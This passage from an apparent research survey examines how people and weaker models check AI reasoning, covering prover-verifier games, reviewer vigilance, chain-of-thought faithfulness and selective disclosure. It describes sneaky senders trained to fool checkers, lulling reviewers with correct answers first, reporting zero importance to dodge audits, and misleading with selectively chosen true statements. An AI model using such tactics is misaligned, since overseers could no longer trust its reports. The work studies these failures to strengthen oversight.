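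Reliability probably also falls when nearly every check passes. Psychologists have found that people searching images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that this also happens to radiologists and airport security staff and has proved hard to prevent. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention. For an organizer looking for one conflict among 20 requirements, the rate is only 5%.

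A reviewer's recent experience matters too. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied how people supervising AI agents handled defects that gave no visible sign. When the previous task had visibly failed, they resolved 12 of 24 such defects. When one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect, they resolved 1 of 11. The samples are small, but if the effect is real, a sender could make a reviewer less careful just by giving a few good answers first.

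### Simulations with a second AI model as the checker

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tried a looser version of this kind of review, which they call prover–verifier deliberation. One language model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims. A second model accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the subclaim it finds most doubtful. The first model can then defend its answer or change it. In most of the tests, the exchange ends in rejection if the second model has taken 12 turns without giving a verdict.

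No people took part, so the results can't be used to estimate c. The guarantee doesn't apply either, because the second model chooses which challenges to make, their chance of exposing an error is unknown, and the model can accept without making any.

The researchers wanted to know whether answers that the second model accepted without any change were more often correct than the rest. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that covers many subjects. Zhang and colleagues report these results:

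| Test | Answering model | Checking model | Correct if accepted unchanged | Correct otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% |
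| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong answers unchanged, but only 25% of its correct ones. The difference may be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues explain it as Haiku challenging claims it partly understood and accepting those it couldn't judge at all. If they are right, a person reviewing an argument far outside their field could make the same mistake.

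Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each GPQA question. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence and mentioned that the checker was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18. These are fairly good results against two simple strategies, but soundness would require a limit on how often the checker accepts wrong answers, whatever strategy the sender uses.

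A much simpler method did about as well on GPQA. Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and the agreed answer was correct 91.5% of the time. Haiku accepted 77% of Sonnet's answers unchanged, and 84.2% of these were correct. When Haiku had to make at least one challenge first, it accepted 65%, of which 89.9% were correct. Repeated questioning and Haiku's review made partly different mistakes, and when both approved an answer, it was correct 96.3% of the time. The paper's figures for Sonnet and Haiku also differ from those in the table, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

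### When splitting an argument goes wrong

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the research organization Ought (2020) tested what it called factored evaluation, in which each judge sees only one step of an argument.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Some judges saw the main claim and the subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations. The procedure accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely.

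Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the most favourable way of combining the judges' estimates, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But the researchers chose that method after seeing the data, and other methods gave much worse results. Under a more ordinary rule, for example, the procedure accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought's staff also wrote the claims and picked ones that suited short arguments, so the procedure might do worse on claims from other sources.

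The judges accepted some false claims because they didn't notice a gap in one of the steps. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both sounded relevant, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert couldn't point this out because rebuttals had to be quotations, and no quotation stated the gap.

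In other cases, the evidence that would have corrected a step was elsewhere in the review. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which fits teenagers. A reader of the whole review could tell they were immature adults, partly because one was a college graduate, but the clues were too scattered to fit into a short quotation.

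A conference schedule doesn't have this problem, because every conflict breaks at least one requirement on the list, and the organizer can see that by checking that requirement alone. Nobody had such a list for the film reviews, so nobody could calculate q. Ought suggested letting the second expert write rebuttals in their own words, but had not yet tested the idea.

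## Training a sender to write reasoning that can be checked

Ought's judges had to work with the arguments as the experts wrote them. When the sender is an AI model, its developers can train it to write arguments that are easier to check.

Ordinary training can make a model's reasoning harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It got more answers right, but its solutions grew longer, used several approaches to each question, and eventually became mostly unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

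### The prover–verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed training the sender and the checker together, with partly opposed goals. In one experiment, on a visual search task, the researchers froze a trained checker and then optimized a sender to get its claims accepted. A checker that had trained against a sender rewarded only for acceptance accepted only true claims, while one that had trained with a sender that shared its goal accepted only false ones.

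Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to written solutions. The checker reads a problem with a proposed solution and gives a score v between 0 and 1, which estimates whether the answer is correct. Half of the solutions come from a helpful sender and half from a sneaky one, and the checker's penalty is its average error over both. The helpful sender's job is to give right answers, and the sneaky sender's job is to give wrong ones. Let q be 1 if a sender has done its job and 0 if it hasn't. Its reward r(v, q) must satisfy two conditions:

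r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂,

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

So a solution that does the job always gets a higher reward than one that fails, and among solutions that do the job, the most convincing one gets the highest reward. The checker sees only one solution at a time, unlike the judge of a debate.

In the theory, the checker chooses its scoring rule first, knowing that both senders will then choose their best replies. Kirchner and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium, where nobody can gain by choosing differently, the helpful sender's solutions are all correct and all score 1, while every possible wrong solution scores 0. If some wrong solution scored above 0, the sneaky sender would send it, or a wrong solution with a higher score, and the checker would incur a penalty that a perfect scoring rule would have avoided.

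The proof assumes a perfect scoring rule and counts a solution as correct whenever its final answer is right. A checker that solved every problem itself and ignored the reasoning would satisfy the theorem, and the helpful sender wouldn't have to write anything readable. Developers who want readable reasoning therefore use a checker that is too weak to solve the problems alone, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a weak checker can reach the equilibrium.

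### The test on grade-school maths

In the main experiment, Kirchner and colleagues used a checker trained with a thousandth as much computation as the sender. One model played both senders, with a prompt that assigned its role. In each round, the researchers trained the checker on solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the sender against that checker. They started every round from the original models, so only the checker's collection of examples changed between rounds.

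Early on, a wrong solution could score well without looking like mathematics. One, for a problem about how many glasses of lemonade were left after a sale, discussed the meaning of "lemonade" and the families of women who sell it. By round 3 the errors were much harder to spot. In one problem, Tom and Jerry paint rooms totaling 1,150 square feet and split the cost. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50, so they need 2.875 gallons, buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky sender wrote that 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25, rounded up to four gallons, and concluded that each pays $100.

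The checkers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new senders only to attack them, using three different rewards. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against the checker a hundredth the size of the sender. Against the smaller checker, two of the three still succeeded until round 4.

To test whether people benefited too, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution and collected about 16,000 judgments. The contractors judged the helpful sender's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, they judged them about as well as they had judged the original model's solutions, although the helpful sender now solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model that Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only for correct answers, a loss of accuracy called the legibility tax. In *Mitigating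 Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60% for the helpful sender and 80% for the model rewarded only for correct answers.

The contractors in this study saw the helpful sender's honest mistakes, but no solutions written to deceive them. An earlier pilot with ten contractors did include such solutions, and the contractors caught fewer of those from later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have distorted the result. If the effect is real, the game also produces a sender that is better at deceiving people.

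The size of the checker strongly affected how the sender wrote. When the checker was a ten-thousandth the size of the sender, the sender filled its solutions with phrases about defining "useful concepts". Its solutions were accurate but hard to read when the checker was as large as the sender. Kirchner and colleagues suspect these effects are real but can't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused them.

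### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Part of the legibility tax may arise because the sender has to find and explain the answer in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using a second model for the explanation, and Kim and Lee have tried this. They first train a solver only for correct answers, then leave it unchanged. A "faithful" translator rewrites the solver's work to make it easy to check, but must keep the solver's answer. A "sneaky" translator receives the correct answer and must argue for a different one.

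Kim and Lee prove that the checker and the two translators are in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the checker accepts its translation whenever that answer is right, and the checker rejects every solution with a wrong answer. If the solver makes a mistake, the faithful translator repeats it and the checker rejects the translation. As in the original game, the proof relies on a perfect scoring rule.

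They tested the idea on 1,024 grade-school problems, with a version of Llama 2 as solver and translator and a smaller Qwen2 model as checker:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Trained solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Sender from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator's accuracy isn't surprising, because its prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The sender from the ordinary game also couldn't reason privately before writing its solution, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low score. They didn't test the important question of whether the translations are easier for people to check.

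In one of the paper's examples, which is discouraging, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator works out that today's number is 126 and then gives the correct answer, 168. The sneaky translator writes the same steps but gives 126 as the answer. Neither shows the addition of 42 and 126, so a reader has to supply the step that separates the right answer from the wrong one. Before training, the faithful translator was wordier but included the addition.

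### Self-proving models

A developer can also keep the checker fixed and train only the sender. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) start from a checker that a person has written and proved sound, meaning that it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s (the soundness error), whatever the sender does. They call a model β-self-proving if, for questions drawn from a given distribution, the checker accepts its answer with probability at least β. Such a model answers correctly with probability at least β − s on questions from that distribution.

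Their example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. Suppose the model claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. As proof it sends the coefficients 1 and −1, and the checker confirms that

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

It also confirms that 53 divides both numbers, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, 53, so none can be larger than 53.

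If the model claims 51, the check fails because 51 doesn't divide 212. A claim of 1 passes the divisibility test, but no coefficients can produce 1, because both inputs are multiples of 53 and so is any sum of their multiples. In this example s is zero, and the checker needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions.

Amit and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

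| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the coefficients. They helped far more than rewards did, and training with rewards took over a month on a single graphics processor. The model also proved its answers for some pairs of numbers that need more steps than its training examples showed, so it had learned to do more than copy out the algorithm.

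The model trained on plain examples gave a right answer without a valid proof for nearly four pairs in ten. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong. But bad training can't make the checker accept a false answer, so it can only make the model less useful.

But someone has to write a sound checker for each kind of question. This is easy for greatest common divisors, where the receiver could also run Euclid's algorithm without help. Nobody has a sound checker for solutions in ordinary prose, so Kirchner and colleagues trained a checker instead.

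### What a learned checker can miss

A learned checker may perform well on average and still have a weakness that a sender can exploit every time. If a sender can fool it on one problem in a thousand, its average error is 0.1%, but its error on that problem is 100%. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) study this difference between average and worst-case error in *Neural Interactive Proofs*. They show that without the restrictions in Anil and colleagues' original game, its equilibria no longer match the sound and complete proof systems. They restore the match with a game of several rounds whose penalties depend on the worst case. Kirchner and colleagues' theorem can rely on average error only because it assumes that this error is exactly zero, which rules out exceptions.

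Developers can't measure the worst case by trying examples. Hammond and Adam-Day trained GPT-4o mini to judge whether Python programs did what their descriptions required, with help from the stronger GPT-4o. The best versions of this training raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by around 11% compared with training it alone. They warn that their methods don't guarantee safety in their current form, and that the training partly teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

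*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) analyses what a checker can learn from examples. Suppose a developer has N candidate checkers, one of which is perfect, and picks any that makes no mistakes on a set of labelled solutions. To be 99% sure that the chosen checker's error rate on new solutions from the same source is at most 1%, the developer needs about 100 × ln(100N) examples, or roughly 1,850 for a million candidates.

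This guarantee no longer holds if the sender can keep trying. If the checker rejects the fifth step of a solution, the sender can rewrite that step and resubmit it, and with enough attempts a faulty version is likely to pass. The rewritten versions may also differ from everything in the training examples, and then the 1% error rate no longer applies. The conference organizer in Zhang and colleagues' model could rely on a false-pass bound that held whatever the sender did, but nobody knows how to calculate one for a checker like Kirchner's.

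Balcan and colleagues also describe a "trustable" checker, which for most problems accepts no faulty reasoning at all, whoever wrote it. To train one, the developer needs a reliable source that supplies every solution the checker should accept for each training problem. If the problems have too many correct solutions to list and the developer sees only one for each, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to N instead of its logarithm. A million candidates could require millions of examples.

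### When the real reasons matter

Kim and Lee's translator writes its argument after the solver has found the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls reasoning "post-hoc" if a model constructs it to justify an answer it has already settled on. Kim and Lee call their translator faithful, but they mean only that it keeps the solver's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) uses a much stricter definition, in which a faithful explanation identifies every factor that mattered to the model's decision and correctly describes how those factors led to it.

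A receiver who can check every step and only wants to know whether the answer is right doesn't need faithfulness in this strict sense. The coefficients 1 and −1 prove that 53 is the greatest common divisor even if the model guessed them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes what to expect when researchers alter a model's internal state to push it towards a wrong answer. The model may state false premises, or it may state true ones and draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. A careful checker can catch both errors without knowing what caused them.

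The real reasons matter when the receiver wants to know how the sender will behave in other cases. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and cites the applicant's low income and short credit history. Both facts are true and are acceptable reasons under the bank's rules. If the model would have approved the same applicant at a different address, the bank needs to know, but checking the stated reasons won't reveal it.

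An auditor looking for the real reasons should start with the solver's own working, because the translator wrote its version for a different purpose. This is also a reason not to train the solver to make its working look good. Kirchner and colleagues warn that such pressure could make a model more likely to hide its intentions.

Even the solver's working may be misleading. Researchers often test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, they count its reasoning as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes this method, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and a model can mention a hint that didn't influence its reasoning. The bank can test more directly by changing only the address on the application and running the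 model again.

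## Drawing conclusions from true statements the sender has selected

The bank's model gave two true reasons for rejecting the loan and may have left out a third. A receiver can check every statement in such a message and still form a false belief, because the checks don't cover how the sender chose what to include.

If a sender proves a thousand theorems and sends only the one that suits its purposes, that theorem is still true. But most claims that people care about are uncertain, and true facts only make them more or less likely. How much a fact should change the receiver's belief in such a claim depends partly on what the sender would have mentioned if things had been different.

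In Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line*, one of two sealed boxes, A and B, contains a diamond. A clever arguer offers to speak for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B outbids the other. The arguer first writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with true signs that favour B, such as a blue stamp, and leaves out every sign that favours A. The written conclusion is no evidence that B holds the diamond, because the arguer would have written the opposite for the other owner. The blue stamp is still some evidence, since boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty ones.

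Yudkowsky uses a coin in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* to show how much the selection matters. The coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads depends on how the speaker chose those flips:

| What the speaker does | Probability that the coin favours heads |
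|---|---|
| Picks flips 4, 6 and 9 before seeing any results | 89% |
| Reports three heads at random whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Reports every head and no tails | 6% |

Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. In the first case the odds are 8 to 1. In the last case the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails, so the odds are 1 to 16. In the middle case the listener learns only that there were at least three heads, which happens 99.7% of the time if the coin favours heads and 70% of the time if it favours tails.

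The listener should therefore ask how likely this speaker was to say these words in each case. Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing unwelcome arguments as "filtered". Someone who knows the best arguments for their own side can't assume that an opponent has left out more of them. The warning signs are strongest when a person first hears about a subject from only one side.

### Hard evidence and silence

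Economists have studied senders who can hide evidence but can't fake it. In *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) define hard evidence by who could have sent it. The sender has private information, called its type t, and M(t) is the set of messages that a sender of type t can send. A message m proves that the sender's type is one that can send m.

Their example is a person who may or may not be able to play the piano. A pianist can play a sonata or bang on the keys, while anyone else can only bang on the keys. Playing the sonata therefore proves that the person can play, but banging on the keys doesn't show whether they can. Factors of 8,051 other than 1 and itself prove that it isn't prime in the same way, because no prime has such factors.

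A receiver can sometimes learn everything from a sender who would prefer to hide it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed this separately in 1981. Suppose cars are worth $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000, in equal numbers. Each owner knows their car's value and can prove it at no cost or stay silent. Buyers pay what they expect the car to be worth.

If the owner of a $3,000 car stays silent along with owners of cheaper cars, buyers pay an average that is below $3,000, so the owner would do better to prove the car's value. If only the owners of $3,000 cars stayed silent, buyers would pay $3,000 for any silent owner's car, and the other owners would stay silent too. So the owners of $3,000 cars must prove their value. Buyers then know that a silent owner's car is worth at most $2,000, so the owners of $2,000 cars must prove their value for the same reason. The owners of $1,000 cars get $1,000 whether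 or not they stay silent. Buyers therefore learn the value of every car, a result that economists call unraveling.

In general, the receiver assumes the worst that is consistent with what the sender has proved, and this assumption turns out to be correct. But the argument needs several conditions, and it fails if buyers don't know that every owner has proof or if proof is too expensive. If proof costs $1,200 and nobody provides it, buyers pay $2,000 for any car. The owner of a $3,000 car would keep only $1,800 after proving its value, so the owner does better by staying silent.

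The buyer must also be able to reward better evidence with a better offer. Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that full disclosure may not happen when the receiver can only buy or refuse. If the price is fixed at $1,900 and the average car is worth $2,000, buyers may buy without any proof. The owner of a $3,000 car then gains nothing by providing proof, and one buyer in three gets a $1,000 car. The receiver must also know which way the sender wants to sway them. If a man sometimes wants to seem rich and sometimes poor, the receiver can't interpret what he leaves out by assuming the worst.

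Real receivers often aren't suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple disclosure game in a laboratory. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest, and on average they correctly predicted how receivers would react. Many receivers underestimated how bad the withheld information was unless they got repeated feedback. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which senders chose from a larger pool of evidence. Their results suggest that choosing which pieces to show matters more than simply hiding pieces.

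### A sender who may have nothing to show

The man whose service records skip 2023 may be hiding a bad year, or he may have lost the record. In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye modeled this situation with a sender who has evidence only some of the time and can't prove it when he has none.

Suppose the value v of something is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability q the sender can prove v, and otherwise the sender can prove nothing. The sender wants the receiver's estimate of v to be as high as possible. Let s be the receiver's estimate when the sender stays silent. A sender with evidence shows it when v is above s and hides it when v is below s.

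Two groups of senders are silent. Those without evidence are a fraction 1 − q of all senders, and their average value is 1/2. Those hiding evidence are a fraction qs, with an average value of s/2. The receiver's estimate must equal the average over both groups:

s = [(1 − q)/2 + qs²/2] / [(1 − q) + qs].

Multiplying out gives

qs² + 2(1 − q)s − (1 − q) = 0.

If evidence is available half the time, this becomes s² + 2s − 1 = 0, so s = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If it is available 90% of the time, the equation is 9s² + 2s − 1 = 0, and s is about 0.24. The estimate after silence falls slowly as q rises, and is still about 0.09 when q is 99%. When q reaches 1, s is 0 and the unraveling is complete, as before.

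When some senders conceal what they could prove, the receiver underestimates those who have no proof. Senders without proof are worth 0.5 on average, but the receiver estimates their value at 0.41 when q = 1/2 and 0.24 when q = 90%. About 29% of silent senders are hiding something in the first case, and about 68% in the second. The receiver can't tell which ones, so a sender who conceals a value of 0.05 gets the same estimate as an honest sender who is worth 0.95 but has no proof.

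*Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) extends this comparison to senders with many pieces of evidence. A receiver who believes that the sender has more evidence, in a sense the paper makes precise, responds less favourably to every message, at least in the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. Rappoport connects this with a finding that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence, because they notice which tests the prosecution hasn't mentioned. By the same reasoning, a reader should be more suspicious of a gap in a report by an AI system that has searched the whole literature than of the same gap in a report by a student who has read three papers.

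Selective disclosure also affects what people do before they have any evidence. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman describe a manager who cares only about today's share price and must choose between two projects. The safe one is worth 4, and the risky one is worth 6 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 3. If investors expect the safe project, they price silence at 4. A manager who secretly picks the risky one can then announce a 6 if it succeeds and stay silent if it fails, so the share price is either 6 or 4. The manager therefore prefers the risky project, and investors would be wrong to expect the safe one. In their model, such gambling can cost a firm nearly half its possible value, but never more than half.

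### Choosing which fact to check

A receiver who has time to check only one fact can use what the sender says to choose which one. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) give the example of an employer considering a candidate who has held two jobs. Suppose the candidate's performance in each job is scored from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. The employer wants to hire the candidate if the two scores add up to at least 1, but can call only one of the previous employers. The candidate knows both scores and wants the job regardless of what they are.

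If the employer ignores what the candidate says, the best rule is to call the first previous employer and hire if that score is at least 1/2. This rule is wrong a quarter of the time. A better rule is to ask the candidate to name a job with a score of at least 2/3, call that employer, and hire if the score is confirmed. It is wrong only a sixth of the time, for example when it hires someone with scores of 0.7 and 0.1 or rejects someone with 0.6 and 0.6.

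No rule does better. To see the difficulty, compare three candidates:

- Ann has scores of 0.6 and 0.6, and deserves the job.
- Ben has 0.6 and 0.3, and doesn't.
- Cat has 0.3 and 0.6, and doesn't.

Whatever Ann says, the employer either rejects her, which is a mistake, or hires her after at most one call. If the employer hires her after calling the first job, Ben could have been hired by telling the same story, and if the call went to the second job, Cat could have. Even if the employer chooses at random, the probabilities of a mistake with Ann, Ben and Cat add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle, because the three candidates form an L on a graph of the scores. By covering the graph with such triples, they show that every rule leads to a mistake at least a sixth of the time.

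With two facts of any kind, the best rule errs at most a third of the time. Let d be the share of candidates who deserve to be accepted. A rule that rejects everybody errs with probability d. The employer could instead ask for both scores, check one at random, and accept if the claimed scores are acceptable and the checked one is true. Anyone who lies about either score then fails at least half the time, so this rule errs with probability at most (1 − d)/2. For any d, at least one of d and (1 − d)/2 is at most 1/3.

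The random check is essential for some claims. Suppose a lawyer says that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one. Neither account alone shows a contradiction. The judge should make the lawyer state both accounts first, then pick a witness at random to investigate. The lawyer then can't adapt the story to the judge's choice, just as a sender in the sum-check protocol can't adapt its first message to the challenge.

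In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) tested a version with scores from 1 to 9. When senders chose which score to reveal, they usually revealed the higher one and exaggerated the other. Receivers earned about the same whether they or the senders chose which score was revealed. In both cases, they earned less than they would have by following the best rule, which was to accept a sender with at least one score of 7 or more.

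The choice of what to check also matters for the bank. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that reports how strongly each part of its input affected its answer. An auditor changes one part at a time, runs the model again, and penalizes the model by the square of the difference between the reported and measured effects. Suppose changing the address would flip the answer half the time and the auditor tries three changes. Because the measurement is noisy, even a truthful report has an average penalty of 0.25/3, or about 0.08, while a report of zero has an average penalty of about 0.33.

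So far, the model does better by reporting honestly. But if the auditor saves effort by checking only the parts that the model reports as important, the model can avoid both the check and the penalty by reporting zero for the address. The auditor can counter this by choosing some checks independently of the report.

With a second sender, a receiver can learn the truth from very weak evidence. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a court setting damages, where the first lawyer wants a high figure, the second wants a low one, and both know the true amount. Only the second lawyer has evidence, which can do no more than disprove a particular wrong figure. The judge accepts the first lawyer's figure unless the second lawyer disproves it, in which case the judge accepts the second lawyer's figure. If the damage was $40,000 and the first lawyer asks for $70,000, the second can disprove that figure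 and propose $0. The first lawyer therefore does best to ask for $40,000, which the second can't disprove. The judge learns the exact amount without knowing anything about the damage beforehand, but as in debate, this depends on an opponent who knows the truth and wants to expose an exaggeration.

### When no program can model the speaker

All of these receivers have to work out how the sender would behave in every possible situation. For Dye's model, this required solving only one quadratic equation. Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, argued in the 2020 post *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that in general no computer can do it, even if the speaker follows a simple program.

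A listener hears a series of statements and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Demski shows that the listener can't meet all four of these conditions:

1. **Rich hypotheses.** It gives some probability, however small, to every way a computer program could list statements, as long as the statements don't contradict each other.
2. **Trust.** It believes that the speaker is honest, so if it learned that the speaker would state X, it would believe X.
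3. **Minimal consistency.** Its probabilities for X and for "not X" never add up to more than 1.
4. **Computability.** A program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy.

The proof uses a speaker that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. This speaker can be a short program that goes through all proofs in order and states the conclusion of each valid one. The first condition requires the listener to give this speaker some probability, say one in a million.

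Suppose the listener hears exactly this list. The probability the listener assigned in advance to hearing the first n statements gets smaller as n grows, but it never falls below one in a million, because the complete list has at least that probability. The decreases must therefore shrink toward zero. After enough statements, the listener is at least 90% sure that the speaker will continue with the list for ever.

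Every theorem appears somewhere on the list. For any theorem X, the listener is now at least 90% sure that the speaker will eventually state X, and because it trusts the speaker, it must give X a probability of at least 90%. If "not X" is a theorem, then "not X" gets at least 90%, so X gets at most 10%. By the fourth condition, a program could estimate the listener's probability for any sentence to within 10 percentage points and answer "yes" if the estimate is above 50%. It would answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every sentence that Peano arithmetic refutes.

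No program can always stop with a "yes" or a "no" and answer "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence, even if it may answer either way for sentences that are neither. Logicians call the theorems and the refutable sentences recursively inseparable. Suppose there were such a program, D. We can use a method of Gödel's to write a sentence G about whole numbers that is true exactly when D answers "no" to G.

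If D answers "no" to G, it does so after finitely many steps, and Peano arithmetic can prove the result of any finite computation. It can therefore prove that D answers "no", and so prove G, but D must answer "yes" to theorems. If D answers "yes" to G, Peano arithmetic can prove that D doesn't answer "no", which refutes G, so D should have answered "no". D gives a wrong answer either way, unless Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. A listener that meets the first three conditions therefore can't meet the fourth.

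The difficulty for the listener in this proof is that it must believe now everything it expects a trusted speaker to say eventually. It can easily predict what the speaker will say next, since it could run the same program.

The proof still works if the listener trusts the speaker much less than completely. Suppose the listener would give X a probability of 90% on learning that the speaker will state it, and is 90% sure of the list. Every theorem still gets at least 81% and every refutable sentence at most 19%, so a program could separate the two just as easily. The listener could avoid this result through distrust only by doubting the speaker so much that some theorems stay at 50% or below even after the speaker states them.

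Another objection is that the argument requires logical omniscience, meaning knowledge of every consequence of one's beliefs, which is impossible for a computer. Demski replies that the third condition requires far less. A listener could satisfy it without knowing any logic by giving every sentence a probability of 50%. A computer can also satisfy the first condition if it only has to predict which words it will hear. The listener needs logical omniscience when it draws conclusions about mathematics from its predictions about the speaker.

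Demski points to logical induction, a method Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, as a way of relaxing these demands. It treats probabilities like market prices, which change as traders find bets that exploit inconsistencies. A computer can run it, but its probabilities may be inconsistent at any given moment. A reasoner using it could be 90% sure that the speaker is reliable and will state X, yet give X only 40% until the traders have had time to exploit the conflict. Demski concludes that a reasoner can't have both an unrestricted ability to predict what it will hear and fully coherent beliefs about what the words describe.

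The theorem rules out a general method that would correct for selection by every possible speaker. A listener facing a car dealer can still give up the first condition and consider only a limited range of simple speakers, as the economic models do, but may then be wrong about a speaker outside that range.

### When every statement comes with a proof

Attaching proofs helps with this problem. A receiver that gets a theorem with its proof can run a checker and accept the theorem without a theory of why the sender chose it. Demski's result would apply again if the receiver also had to predict every proof the sender will ever produce and believe those theorems in advance. It doesn't need to, because it can wait for each proof to arrive.

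A sender can mislead a receiver about unproved claims by choosing which proved theorems to share. In an earlier post, *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski gives a method that works on any receiver whose probabilities are computable, obey the elementary rules of logic and are never zero for a theorem. Let x be an unproved conjecture that the receiver considers 50% likely. The sender looks for a theorem t that the receiver would consider at most 50% likely if it assumed x. Such a theorem must exist, because otherwise the receiver's probabilities would separate theorems from refutable sentences.

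The sender then proves "if x, then t", which is a theorem because t is. For the listener, this rules out the case where x is true and t is false, which accounted for at least half of x's probability. If it was exactly half, x has 25 percentage points left against 50 for "not x", so its probability falls to one third. The sender can repeat this with a new theorem each time, and after ten rounds the odds on x are at most 1 to 1,024. Applying the same method to "not x" raises the probability of x instead. In both cases, the sender proves only true statements.

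The listener in the theorem updates only on the statement "if x, then t". A human mathematician who read the proof would notice that it never uses x and therefore proves t. Learning t would also rule out cases where x and t are both false, which could undo much of the damage.

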